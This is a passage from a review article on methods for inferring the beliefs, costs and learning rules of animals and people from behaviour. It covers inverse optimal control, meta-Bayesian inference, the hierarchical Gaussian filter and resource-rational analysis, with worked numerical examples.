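The reviewers at NeurIPS, which published the paper, liked the idea of feeding θ into the policy network. Their main complaint was the lack of real data. One called parameter recovery necessary but insufficient, and asked whether the method predicted held-out behavior better than the simpler Bayesian model that earlier researchers had fitted to the same task and, if it only matched that model, what more it explained. Others asked how many trials the method needs and how it compares with existing methods on simpler problems. The analysis of sample size satisfied them, but they still considered the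 paper borderline without a test on animals or people. Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, later reported the first fits to monkeys.

### When the controls are hidden too

In the firefly task, a computer records the animal's control signals, which are its joystick movements. For an arm movement, the control signals are muscle activations or neural commands, and the experimenter often records only the hand's path. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, infer costs and noise levels from such recordings alone.

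Their method treats the true state and the agent's belief as one combined system. For a candidate θ, the experimenter starts with a Gaussian distribution over what the agent might believe and uses it to predict the next state and the next belief together. The experimenter then multiplies the likelihood of θ by the predicted probability of the observed next state. That state also narrows down what the agent might believe, since if the hand moves left, the agent probably believes its target is on the left. The experimenter repeats the calculation for each step.

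The method approximates the dynamics as linear around the recorded trajectory, which keeps all the distributions Gaussian. One backward pass through the trajectory gives the agent's control rule for a given θ, and one forward pass gives the likelihood. The experimenter doesn't need to train a network or sample the agent's observations.

Straub and colleagues simulated four tasks, with 100 parameter settings for each task and 50 trajectories for each setting. They estimated the cost of control, the cost of still moving at the end, the motor noise and the observation noise. Their baseline was a method that models randomness in the agent's choices but not what the agent can see.

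| Task | Median error, new method | Median error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11% | 93% |
| Navigating to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

In the reaching task, the baseline estimated the noise levels poorly even when it had the true control signals, so missing control signals can't account for all of its errors.

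Another test addresses the confusion between beliefs and rewards. An agent has to reach a target in a room with a light, and its measurements of its own position get noisier with horizontal distance from the light. With the noise level that Straub and colleagues chose, the standard deviation of a measurement is 1.0 at a distance of five units and 0.2 at a distance of one. The agent first goes to the light to work out where it is, then heads for the target. An observer might wrongly conclude that the agent finds the light rewarding.

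The model allowed for both explanations, with one parameter for perceptual noise and another for attraction to the light. The simulated agent was not attracted to the light. From 100 trajectories, the new method estimated both parameters close to their true values, while the baseline wrongly inferred that the agent preferred the side of the room with the light. The researchers call their method a first step toward distinguishing actions that seek information from actions that pursue a goal directly.

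The method's Gaussian beliefs can't represent an agent that thinks it is in one of two separate places, and estimating many parameters at once may lead to local maxima or to several equally good answers. The experimenter must also supply equations for the dynamics and the noise, leaving only some parameter values unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) covers the case where the analyst doesn't know the agent's observation probabilities and assumes no particular formula for them.

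When there are only a few hypotheses, an experimenter can simulate each one and look for its characteristic patterns in the data. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* does this for two possible goals, keeping position errors small or keeping velocity errors small. Unlike the people, the monkeys could not be asked which goal they were pursuing, so it had to be inferred from their movements. This approach infers the subject's goal but not its beliefs.

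### Single movements and the shape of the cost

Some movements involve only one decision, such as how hard to throw a bean bag at a target. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) models a person who combines an uncertain view of the target with a prior belief about where targets usually are, then chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost. For most cost functions this choice has no exact formula, so the researchers train a network that takes the person's parameters and perception as inputs and returns the best action, much as Kwon and colleagues do for steering. "Amortized" means doing the computation once, in advance.

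The network is trained to minimize the cost function directly, so the researchers don't have to compute correct answers beforehand. Training took 10 minutes, after which drawing 20,000 samples of plausible parameters for a typical set of 60 trials took 10 seconds. With a quadratic cost, which has an exact solution, the network recovered parameters as accurately as the exact solution did across 100 simulated data sets.

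The samples show which combinations of parameters would explain the data about equally well. Straub and colleagues simulated a person who tends to undershoot. Such a person may expect targets to be close or may consider overshooting worse than undershooting, and the samples included both explanations and many mixtures of them. Fixing either the prior or the cost at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate. The researchers stress that the ambiguity comes from the model itself and would remain even with an exact solution.

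Even the simpler quadratic model is ambiguous, because the pull toward the prior depends only on the ratio between the person's perceptual noise and the width of the prior. Someone with sharp senses and a narrow prior can be pulled as strongly as someone with dull senses and a broad prior, and action noise can hide the remaining difference between them. Straub and colleagues therefore fixed the perceptual noise at its true value when they tested the quadratic case.

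Varying how clearly the person sees the target can help separate a prior from a cost. In one simulation, the cost function stays the same, but the prior gets 20% of the weight when the target is clear and 50% when it is blurred, measured on the model's logarithmic scale. With 45 trials at each level of clarity, Straub and colleagues estimated both the prior and the cost of effort with good precision, while 90 trials at a single level left more uncertainty.

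They also fitted seven cost functions to data from people who threw bean bags, slid a virtual puck or reproduced a force, and show results for one participant from each task. For the bean-bag thrower, the estimated prior was close to the true average distance of the targets, and an asymmetric cost fitted slightly better than the others. They could not distinguish between the cost functions using the puck data. For the person reproducing a force, the estimated prior changed greatly with the assumed cost function, so an experimenter who picked a cost function for convenience could have badly misjudged what this person expected.

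## Meta-Bayesian inference: estimating what a subject believes about change and noise

In the force-reproduction task, the estimate of the person's prior depended heavily on which cost function the researchers assumed. An experimenter can treat the cost function as unknown too, fit several combinations of prior and cost, and see which the behavior supports best. Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010), in *Observing the Observer (I)*, set out a general method for doing this with people who learn from a series of events. They call it meta-Bayesian because it applies Bayes' rule both to the subject's beliefs about the world and to the experimenter's beliefs about the subject.

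### One model inside another

Daunizeau and colleagues describe the subject with two models. The perceptual model contains the subject's assumptions about how hidden facts produce what they see and hear, and it determines how each new event changes their beliefs. The response model connects those beliefs to measurable behavior, such as a choice or a reaction time. When the measured behavior is a decision, the response model includes a loss function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. The parameters θ therefore consist of perceptual parameters θₚ and response parameters θᵣ.

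If *u* is the event on trial *k*, *b* the subject's belief and *y* the response, then

$$b_k = f(b_{k-1}, u_k; \theta_p), \qquad y_k \sim p(y \mid b_k; \theta_r)$$

The function *f* is Bayes' rule, or an approximation to it, under the subject's own assumptions. The experimenter knows the events, so for any candidate θₚ the whole sequence of beliefs follows by calculation. The experimenter then looks for the parameters that best predict the responses:

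$$\ln p(\theta_p,\theta_r \mid y,u) = \sum_k \ln p\big(y_k \mid b_k(\theta_p,u);\theta_r\big) + \ln p(\theta_p,\theta_r) + \text{const}$$

The second term on the right is the experimenter's prior, which describes how plausible each parameter value is before the data are considered. Daunizeau and colleagues accept that the unrestricted problem has no unique answer, but argue that experimenters usually know enough about a task to fix the form of both models and put priors on the remaining parameters.

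The method is easiest to use when responses don't affect later events. The subject then doesn't have to plan, and the best response is the one with the lowest expected loss on the current trial. If actions do change the hidden state, as pressing the button does for the foraging monkey, the experimenter must again solve the Bellman equation, and Daunizeau and colleagues suggest comparing several approximate solutions.

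They illustrate the method with a subject who estimates the mean of a noisy signal from as few samples as possible. Suppose the signal has a variance of 1, each sample costs *c*, and the subject expects a mean near zero with precision λ. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high λ means a confident expectation.) After *n* samples the subject's remaining variance is 1/(λ + *n*), and the expected loss is that variance plus *cn*. The best number of samples is

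$$n^* = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} - \lambda$$

A subject with λ = 2 and a cost of 0.01 takes eight samples, and so does one with λ = 4 and a cost of about 0.007. You can tell them apart by their answers but not by their sample counts, because a more confident prior pulls the estimate harder toward zero. If the eight samples average 3, the first subject answers 2.4 and the second 2.0. If they average 0.3, the answers are 0.24 and 0.20, and a little random error would hide the difference. Daunizeau and colleagues therefore suggest using strong signals in this task, and point out that an experimenter can find such problems by calculation before testing anyone.

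Researchers choose between whole models by comparing their model evidence, the probability of the data under each model, averaged over the prior on its parameters. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so unneeded flexibility tends to lower its evidence. The usual threshold for strong support is a difference of 3 in the natural logarithm of the evidence, which means the data are about 20 times more probable under one model than under the other.

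The experimenter's own uncertainty also affects the estimated beliefs. If a subject thinks a quantity lies within 0.1 of 0.6, and the experimenter can estimate the 0.6 only to within 0.05, the inferred belief will run from 0.45 to 0.75, making the subject look less sure than they are.

### Beliefs from reaction times

In *Observing the Observer (II)*, Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010) tried the method on reaction times from an earlier brain-imaging experiment. On each trial a volunteer heard one of two tones, briefly saw a face or a house, and pressed a button as quickly as possible to say which it was. The tones predicted the pictures strongly, moderately or not at all, depending on the block, and each block lasted 28 to 40 trials. The volunteers knew that the association would change, but not when or by how much.

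The researchers compared two perceptual models. In the static model, the volunteer assumes that the association never changes, so each new trial matters less as experience builds up. In the dynamic model, the volunteer assumes that the association drifts at a rate set by a volatility parameter, and so gradually discounts old trials. Both perceptual models were paired with the same response model, in which the volunteer trades errors against delay.

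Reaction times are informative because the tone gives the volunteer a prediction before the picture appears. In the model, the belief starts at that prediction and moves toward the right answer while the volunteer looks at the picture. The volunteer responds when the drawbacks of waiting longer outweigh the benefits, and the best moment depends on how far the belief has to move. The earlier analysis had found that volunteers responded faster after more predictive tones.

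In simulations with 100 trials per subject, the method could usually identify the right model, but much more easily when the simulated subjects were dynamic than when they were static. With noise at the level of the real data, the correct model's average advantage in log evidence was 28.6 for dynamic subjects and 1.86 for static ones.

The real data clearly separated the models for 13 of 19 volunteers and favored the dynamic model for 12 of them. This is a useful check because the volunteers had been told about the changes, so the dynamic model should win. But the researchers deliberately chose an implausible competitor, so the result shows that the method can reject a bad model and is weaker evidence that it can choose between two good ones. Some of the other six volunteers may have been static learners, since simulated static learners produced only weak evidence for the static model.

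Daunizeau and colleagues also compared two volunteers whose overall distributions of reaction times were almost identical. The order of their fast and slow responses implied that subject 5 assumed a much more stable association than subject 12 and averaged over more past trials. Subject 5 was also more willing to risk an error to save time.

The researchers had to fix one perceptual parameter in advance, the noise that the volunteers assumed in the pictures, because its effects on the predicted reaction times were so similar to those of volatility that the data could not separate them. They defended a fixed value by arguing that everyone has a lifetime's practice with faces and houses, but conceded that people differ in how well they tell faces from houses.

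### Why beliefs about change matter

*Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* uses the example of choosing a bakery. A disappointing pastry may mean little if the customer has tried only a few, or if quality varies from one pastry to the next. But it may also mean the bakery has hired a new pastry chef, in which case the customer should forget most of their earlier visits. How much the customer should learn from one pastry therefore depends on what they believe about change.

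Behrens, Woolrich, Walton and Rushworth studied this question in the laboratory in 2007 with a task in which the reward probabilities were stable for one stretch and kept changing in another. People gave recent outcomes more weight in the changing stretch, as a Bayesian learner would. But their model needed heavy computation and assumed that everyone learned in the same way, so it was poorly suited to estimating what a particular person believes.

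People don't always consider the possibility of change. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, studied a gambling task with six options whose payoff probabilities sometimes jumped. A Bayesian player would distinguish the luck in each gamble, their ignorance of the odds, and the chance that the odds had just changed. When Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts repeated the experiment with different instructions, Bayesian updating explained the choices no better than a simple learning rule did, and questionnaires showed that participants were unaware of the jumps. An experimenter could still have fitted a volatility parameter to these participants' choices, but it would have described a belief they didn't hold.

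### The hierarchical Gaussian filter

The hierarchical Gaussian filter is the most widely used perceptual model for such tasks. *A Bayesian Foundation for Individual Learning Under Uncertainty* (Mathys, Daunizeau and colleagues, 2011) introduced it to let parameters differ from person to person. *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* (Mathys, Lomakina and colleagues, 2014) extended it and combined it with the two-model approach of Daunizeau and colleagues.

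For events with two outcomes, such as a face or a house after a tone, the filter has three levels:

$$x_1 \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(s(x_2)\big), \qquad x_2^{(k)} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(x_2^{(k-1)},\, e^{\kappa x_3^{(k)}+\omega}\big), \qquad x_3^{(k)} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(x_3^{(k-1)},\, \nu\big)$$

The first level is the picture, with 1 for a house and 0 for a face. The second, *x*₂, is the tendency toward houses, and the S-shaped function *s* turns it into a probability, so *x*₂ = 0 means a 50% chance of a house. This tendency drifts from trial to trial, and the variance of each step depends on the third level, *x*₃. When *x*₃ is high, the relation between tone and picture changes quickly. The parameter ω sets the constant part of the volatility, κ sets how strongly *x*₃ affects it, and ν sets how fast the volatility itself can change.

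The person can't observe *x*₂ or *x*₃, so they keep a best estimate μ and a variance σ for each. Write *v* for the variance of the step they currently expect, which is e raised to the power κμ₃ + ω, and *p* for the probability of a house that their estimate implies. After seeing the picture *u*, they update the second level:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_2^{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{\sigma_2 + v} + p(1-p), \qquad \mu_2^{\text{new}} = \mu_2 + \sigma_2^{\text{new}}\,(u - p)$$

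The difference *u* − *p* is the prediction error. The new variance acts as a learning rate, so a person who is unsure of the tendency, or who expects it to change, revises their estimate more after the same prediction error. Mathys and colleagues call the product of the new variance and the prediction error a precision-weighted prediction error.

The third level learns from a different kind of error:

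$$\delta_2 = \frac{\sigma_2^{\text{new}} + (\mu_2^{\text{new}}-\mu_2)^2}{\sigma_2 + v} - 1, \qquad \mu_3^{\text{new}} = \mu_3 + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\sigma_3^{\text{new}}\,\frac{v}{\sigma_2+v}\,\delta_2$$

In δ₂, the numerator of the fraction is how much the tendency seems to have moved plus the uncertainty that remains, and the denominator is how much uncertainty the person expected. If the tendency moved more than expected, δ₂ is positive and the person raises their estimate of volatility.

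In one of their simulations, Mathys and colleagues start both estimates at 0 with a variance of 1 and set κ = 1, ω = −3 and ν = 0.7. The expected step variance is then e⁻³, or 0.05. If the tone precedes a house on the first trial, the prediction error is 0.5, because the person had predicted a house with probability 0.5. The new variance is 1/(1/1.05 + 0.25) = 0.83, and the estimate rises by 0.83 × 0.5 = 0.42, which corresponds to a 60% chance of a house.

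On the second trial the tone precedes a face, so the prediction error is −0.60. The variance falls to 0.73, the estimate drops by 0.44, and the person again considers the two outcomes about equally likely.

| | Start | After the house | After the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated tendency, μ₂ | 0 | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| Variance of that estimate, σ₂ | 1 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Predicted chance of a house | 50% | 60% | 49% |
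| Estimated volatility, μ₃ | 0 | −0.002 | 0.001 |

The volatility estimate, at the third level, has hardly changed. It fell by a few thousandths after the house, which was slightly less surprising than the person expected given their uncertainty, and rose by a few thousandths after the face, which was slightly more surprising.

Beliefs about volatility have a larger effect over a longer record. Suppose one person settles on a step variance of 0.05 and another on 0.37, as would happen if μ₃ rose from 0 to 2. After many trials with evenly mixed pictures, the variance σ₂ levels off at about 0.42 for the first person and 1.04 for the second. If both then think a house is 50% likely and see a face, the first lowers that probability to 45% and the second to 37%.

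### What fitted parameters can reveal about people

Researchers can use this filter to infer differences in beliefs from differences in learning. Lawson and colleagues (2017) used it to argue that adults with autism overestimate how volatile their surroundings are. Their version links the filter's estimates to reaction times, and *Cultural effects on computational metrics of spatial and temporal context* later applied this version to compare people from different cultures. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) trained people to expect a sound after a picture, and some then reported hearing sounds that had not been played. They attributed these conditioned hallucinations to people giving too much weight to prior expectations.

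Both conclusions depend on the response model. For instance, someone who minds missing a sound more than reporting one that isn't there will also say "yes" more often in silence, even with ordinary expectations.

Some experiments have no behavioral responses to fit. In *Atypical prediction error learning is associated with prodromal symptoms*, people at high risk of psychosis listened passively to a sequence of tones. The researchers calculated the beliefs that would leave a listener least surprised by each sequence. This is a reasonable way to predict brain responses, but these are an ideal listener's beliefs, and the method can't detect whether a patient's beliefs differ from them.

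The third level's parameters are the hardest to estimate. They affect choices only by changing the volatility estimate, which changes the learning rate, which changes the probability of a choice that is partly random. In the two trials above, the parameters' effect on the volatility estimate was almost zero.

Some parameter combinations can't be told apart even with unlimited data. Adding 1 to ω and subtracting 1/κ from the starting value of μ₃ leaves every prediction about the pictures unchanged. Doubling κ also leaves the predictions unchanged if ν and the starting variance at the third level are divided by four and the starting value of μ₃ is halved. Mathys and colleagues therefore advise fixing two of the three quantities ω, κ and the starting value of μ₃ unless the volatility estimate enters the response model directly.

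They tested how well an experimenter could recover the remaining parameters by simulating 320 choices at a time, with 1,000 repetitions for most settings. Four fitting methods could distinguish high values of κ from low ones, though three tended to underestimate κ when the choices were very noisy. But the simulated agents differed only in κ and in how random their choices were. They all had the same ν, and the fit restricted ν to between 0 and 0.005. The simulations are a good test of κ recovery, but they don't show whether an experimenter would notice that two people differ in ν. *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* estimated ν for each participant in a study of stress, and conclusions about ν need a separate recovery test.

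One remedy is to let beliefs about volatility affect behavior in a second way. Mathys and colleagues fitted two response models to one person's 320 choices. The first model held the randomness of the choices constant, while the second let it increase with the person's estimate of volatility. The second model made the data 1,556 times more probable, and with it the researchers could estimate all the third-level parameters, including those they had fixed before. A third model, in which randomness depended on uncertainty about the tendency, did almost as well, so the researchers could not tell from this person's data which of the two beliefs made the choices more random.

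Another remedy is to leave out the third level. *Human orbitofrontal cortex signals decision outcomes to sensory cortex during behavioral adaptations* did this because its participants knew that each block contained only one reversal. The model would not fit a person who tracked changing volatility, but model comparison could show that. Advocates of a Bayesian workflow also recommend running a recovery test on data simulated from the chosen priors before interpreting a fit to real people.

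Comparing models is more dependable than these difficulties suggest. *Comparative Analysis of Behavioral Models for Adaptive Learning in Changing Environments* concludes that behavior can distinguish a model based on the filter from another established model of decisions in changing, noisy settings. However, *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* describes a simpler scheme that adapts in the same way as the filter without explicitly estimating its uncertainty.

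### Volatility or noise

Piray and Daw (2021, 2024) raise a deeper objection that would remain even if every third-level parameter were easy to recover. They argue that both learners and the scientists who study them can easily mistake volatility for stochasticity. For example, a run of bad pastries from a bakery could mean a new chef (volatility) or just an unlucky week (stochasticity).

In the simplest case, a hidden quantity drifts with variance *v* per step, and each observation of it contains noise with variance *s*. The difference between successive observations has variance *v* + 2*s*, so drift and noise both make the observations jump around. But they should have opposite effects on learning, because a learner should follow the jumps more closely the more it attributes them to drift rather than noise.

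| | Volatile world | Noisy world |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility, *v* | 4 | 1 |
| Stochasticity, *s* | 1 | 2.5 |
| Variance of the jumps | 6 | 6 |
| Correlation between one jump and the next | −0.17 | −0.42 |
| Best long-run learning rate | 0.83 | 0.46 |

The jumps are equally large in both worlds, but in the noisy one the next observation is more likely to reverse them. A learner has to notice this pattern across several observations to tell the worlds apart. Someone who misses it may learn almost twice as fast as they should, or about half as fast.

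The experimenter has a related problem, because the best long-run learning rate in this case depends only on the ratio of *v* to *s*. A person who learns quickly may believe that the world is volatile or that their observations are reliable. A model that fixes *s* will attribute any difference in learning rate to *v*. Daunizeau and colleagues met this difficulty when they tried to estimate volatility and the noise in the pictures together.

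In one of Mathys and colleagues' simulations, two agents saw the same 640 inputs and differed only in how much noise they assumed in them. The agent that assumed little noise responded to every fluctuation and came to see the world as more volatile. The agent that assumed more noise attributed most of the variation to sensory noise and kept lowering its estimate of volatility. So if two groups of people differ only in how far they trust their senses, an analysis that leaves out sensory noise could make them appear to differ in their beliefs about change. The finding on autism can't be interpreted as specific to beliefs about volatility without evidence against this possibility.

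The generalized hierarchical Gaussian filter extends the model by letting one hidden quantity influence another's value as well as its rate of change, so experimenters can describe a wider range of beliefs a person might hold. To tell these beliefs apart, they still need a task that varies change and noise separately, or holds one of them fixed in a way the participants understand.

### When people control what they see

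Weiss, Chambon and colleagues (2021) took the second approach in *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures*. Their 24 participants played a card game with two decks, one mostly orange and one mostly blue. On each trial they saw between two and eight cards from one deck and had to judge each card's color from the angle of a bar. Before the game they saw 20 cards from each deck, and the decks stayed the same throughout, so everyone had the same information about how reliable the cards were.

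In one condition, the computer drew the cards and occasionally switched decks, and the participant said which deck it was using. In the other, the participant tried to draw from a target deck by pressing one of two keys, and the link between keys and decks occasionally reversed. The cards were equally informative in both conditions, and an ideal player would have the same beliefs in both.

Weiss and colleagues fitted a model with two parameters, the rate at which the participant expected reversals and the amount of random error in their reasoning. Between sets of cards, the participant's belief changes as the foraging monkey's does when the box stays shut and the light is off, except that one expected reversal rate replaces the two rates for food. The higher this rate, the faster the belief drifts back toward even odds.

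The true rate of change averaged 0.125 per trial. Participants behaved as if it were 0.191 when they only watched and 0.115 when they were in control. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer would start the next trial 75% sure if they assumed a rate of 0.191, and 81% sure if they assumed 0.115. To change their mind, they would then need cards that favored the other answer by about 3 to 1 at the higher rate and about 4 to 1 at the lower one.

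Participants in control took longer to adjust after a reversal. Overall accuracy was the same in both conditions, about 82%, compared with 88% for an ideal player. Weiss and colleagues also made reversals rarer in some blocks and more frequent in others. Having control helped in the stable blocks and hurt in the volatile ones, as would happen if people in control expect fewer reversals.

The researchers checked several other explanations. Random error in reasoning did not differ reliably between the conditions. Participants were also equally sensitive to the strength of the cards in both, which counts against the idea that people in control discounted evidence against their choice. People in control also had to predict what their next key press would bring, whereas observers judged cards they had already seen. To see whether this mattered, the researchers asked another 25 people, who had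 no control, to name either the deck just used or the deck that would come next. How quickly people adjusted did not differ significantly between the two questions.

Weiss and colleagues also recorded magnetic fields from the participants' brains and looked for the reversal rate that best accounted for signals about whether each card agreed with the current belief. As in the fits to the choices, this rate was lower with control, at 0.216 against 0.319. Both values are well above the ones fitted to the choices, so the difference between the conditions is more trustworthy than the absolute level of a "perceived" reversal rate, which depends on how one measures it.

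It is less clear why control has this effect. Weiss and colleagues suggest that people may assume that their own influence over the world changes less often than the world does. They also suggest that a person in control may stay with one key to test whether it really draws from the target deck. The first would be a belief about reversals, but a model that doesn't include strategies for gathering information would also describe the second as a low expected rate of reversals.

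## Resource-rational analysis: the animal's limits, not its errors, explain its behavior

Inverse rational control and the meta-Bayesian method are both used to find mistakes in a subject's beliefs. In their usual forms, they assume that the subject can work out the consequences of those beliefs without time or effort. Resource-rational analysis, a rival account, includes the time and energy that thinking takes. A monkey may know exactly how the boxes work and still miss food, because keeping a careful estimate would take more effort than the extra food is worth.

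The idea goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that a good way of deciding has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind. He concluded that it can be rational to take the first option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, criticize later writers for often using his term "bounded rationality" without saying which limits they meant or how those limits affect performance, which makes the term so vague that infinitely many mental mechanisms fit it.

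In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a more exact standard. They called a program bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Some program always meets this standard, because it compares only programs the machine can run. Lewis, Howes and Singh, among others, later applied the idea to people. Lieder (2020) defines resource rationality as using the reasoning and decision strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited resources.

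The case for this view is strong. Computer scientists believe that no efficient general method exists for solving POMDPs exactly, so a theory that gives an animal unlimited computation starts from a false assumption. Ecologists found systematic biases in how animals forage, and some reconciled these biases with natural selection by adding limits on how much information an animal can process. Lieder and Griffiths also argue that we can't use a list of mental shortcuts to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. We can make that prediction with a theory that derives the shortcut from the task and the person's limits.

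### What the animal maximizes

In a resource-rational analysis, the thing to choose is a mental procedure *h*. It covers what to attend to, how to update a belief, how long to deliberate and how to turn the result into an action. The best procedure is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H}\ \Big( E_\phi[\text{utility} \mid h] - E_\phi[\text{cost of running } h] \Big)$$

where *H* is the set of procedures that the animal's nervous system can carry out. Inverse rational control instead describes the animal's policy as

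$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ E_\theta[\text{utility} \mid \pi]$$

The second formula doesn't penalize thinking or restrict the animal to feasible procedures, but it averages over the world as the animal imagines it, θ. The first averages over the real task, φ, usually on the assumption that evolution or long practice has fitted the procedure to its environment.

The two formulas give different explanations for a monkey that ignores the colored light. Under inverse rational control, the monkey believes that the colors are only weakly related to the food. Under resource rationality, it may know that red means food but find that judging the shade isn't worth the effort. An analyst could also combine a mistaken θ with a penalty for mental effort, but would then have more unknowns to estimate.

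### Paying for precision

Suppose that one of two boxes holds food, each with probability one half, and that the animal can open only one. Before choosing, it can study the lights as closely as it likes. Let *q* be the probability that it ends up opening the right box. Information is measured in bits, and one bit settles a fifty-fifty question. If the food is worth *V* and each bit costs κ, the animal's net payoff is

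$$V q - \kappa\,\big[\,1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)\,\big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best accuracy:

$$q^* = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{-V/\kappa}}$$

| Price per bit, κ | Accuracy when food is worth 1 | Accuracy when food is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 54% | 59% |

When each bit of information subtracts 0.2 from the animal's reward and the food is worth 1, the animal gathers 0.80 bits and nets 0.81 on average. Complete certainty would net 0.80 and a blind guess 0.50. When each bit subtracts 4, certainty would leave the animal with a net loss of 3, so it gathers only about 0.005 bits. It then opens the right box barely more often than chance, and doubling the food hardly changes that.

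An observer might assume that the animal knows where the food is and chooses with a softmax temperature of 0.2, as the simulated forager did. The observer would then infer from the animal's 54% accuracy that food is worth only 0.035 to it, when the true value is 1. An observer who fixed the value of food and fitted the temperature instead would get 5.8 and conclude that the animal is extremely erratic. But the formula for *q*\* is a softmax with a temperature of about 1.44κ, so choices that look random can reflect how hard it is for the animal to get information.

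An animal can also stop looking altogether if gathering information reduces its payoff too much. Suppose the food is in the left box 80% of the time. The formula for *q*\* now gives the confidence up to which gathering information is worthwhile. When food is worth 1 and each bit of information subtracts more than 0.5 from the payoff, that confidence is below 80%. The animal is already 80% sure without looking, so it will open the left box every time, whatever the lights show, just as it would if it believed the lights were meaningless.

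Economists call behavior of this kind rational inattention.

### When the belief itself costs something

Two of the neuroscientists behind inverse rational control have also developed this rival account. In *Principles of frugal inference and control*, Olivos-Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow (2024) modify the POMDP so that the agent is penalized for every bit of information its belief contains about the true state, as well as for missing its target and for moving. The agent knows the true dynamics and the true penalties. The researchers solve the case with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise.

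When the penalty for using information is small, or the penalty for straying from the target is large, the optimal agent updates its beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Once the information penalty passes a threshold relative to the penalty for straying, the agent chooses to leave some uncertainty that it could have removed. It also moves more than it would with no information penalty, either to correct the resulting errors or to keep the state within a range that is easy to track.

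Consider an animal trying to hover over a spot. At each step a gust shifts it by a random amount with variance 1, and it sees its displacement *o* with an error that also has variance 1. Moving is free, each bit costs 2.77, and the animal loses one unit of reward for each unit of squared distance from the spot. An exact Bayesian would move back by 62% of the displacement it sees. Its belief would hold 0.69 bits, and it would lose 3.54 per step in all. The best frugal animal holds 0.5 bits and loses 3.39, and it can do so in two ways:

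$$a_t = \tfrac{1}{2}a_{t-1} - \tfrac{1}{2}o_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad a_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}a_{t-1} - \tfrac{1}{2}o_t$$

Both rules keep the average squared distance at 2 and store half a bit of information. An animal that follows the left-hand rule drifts smoothly, while one that follows the right-hand rule keeps reversing direction.

Olivos-Castillo and her colleagues show that such families of equally good strategies arise generally past the threshold, with infinitely many strategies when an agent has two or more dimensions to control. The strategies range from what they call "credulous" inference, which overweights new observations and needs jerky corrections, to "skeptical" inference, which favors predictions and goes with gradual corrections. In simulations of a hovering drone, the strategies performed equally well under the model they were designed for but differed in how well they worked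 when the drone's mass or arm length changed slightly. The pairing of skeptical inference with gradual correction was among the least robust to these changes.

Given these results, resource-rational analysis differs less from inverse rational control than the two formulas suggest. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues show that each frugal strategy can be described as exact inference with a mistaken model of the world. The credulous agent behaves as if the world oscillated and were full of random disturbances, while the skeptical agent behaves as if the world were unstable but disturbances were small. An analyst who fitted mistaken beliefs to two such animals could attribute opposite errors to them, even though both knew the truth and faced the same costs.

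The hovering example also shows how much the result depends on what the formula penalizes. Here, the animal's last move carries no information about its present position. Both rules reduce the number of bits in the belief by mixing a useful observation with something irrelevant, and it is hard to see how a brain would save energy that way. The formula penalizes only the information in the belief, but a nervous system presumably also uses energy to compute the belief.

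Boominathan and Pitkow (2021), in *Phase transitions in when feedback is useful*, model a higher brain area that tracks a hidden quantity using messages from a sensory area. The higher area can also send down a prediction, which the sensory area subtracts from its signal so that it sends only the remainder. Messages in both directions are noisy and use energy, and the brain minimizes the sum of its squared error and this energy use.

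For a hidden quantity that keeps a fraction *A* of its value from one step to the next, even a tiny upward message is worthwhile only if

$$(1-A^2)\,\frac{U}{S} < \frac{1}{1 + 1/\text{SNR}}$$

Here *U* is the energy weight of the upward channel multiplied by its noise variance, *S* is the variance of the hidden quantity, and SNR is the observations' signal-to-noise ratio. If the random changes and observation errors both have variance 1 and the hidden quantity keeps 90% of its value at each step, upward messages are worth sending until *U* reaches about 23. If the quantity keeps only half its value, the limit is about 1, because each message soon goes out of date.

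Whether the brain should send predictions down depends on how much energy its upward messages use. When they use almost none, feedback has nothing to save, and its noise would only corrupt them. Feedback becomes worthwhile as upward messages use more energy, but when they use too much, the brain's estimate gets so poor that its predictions aren't worth sending, and eventually it is best to send nothing. Feedback is worthwhile only if its channel uses less energy or is less noisy than the upward one. So a brain that fails to use its own predictions may still have an accurate model of the world. These results are theoretical, with no animal data. Boominathan and Pitkow propose testing them by changing how clear a stimulus is, or how slowly it varies, and measuring how strongly the brain suppresses its responses to what it can predict.

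### Mice that look where it pays

Grujic, Brus and colleagues tested a related theory on behavior in *Rational inattention in mice* (2022). Seven mice saw two striped patches, one on each side of a screen, and turned a wheel to bring the more vertical one to the center. A correct choice earned milkshake. The contrast of each patch varied at random. Near-horizontal stripes were more common than near-vertical ones, to match the larger share of neurons that the mouse's visual cortex devotes to near-horizontal stripes.

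Each mouse completed 20 to 50 sessions in each of three reward schemes. Correct choices earned the same reward in one scheme, more for more vertical stripes in another, and more for more horizontal stripes in the third. Choosing the more horizontal patch never earned a reward, even in the third scheme. The schemes differed only in how valuable it was to see particular angles accurately.

The model mouse chooses how to distribute its visual precision over the angles so as to maximize

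$$E[\text{reward}] - K(\bar{k}, \eta)$$

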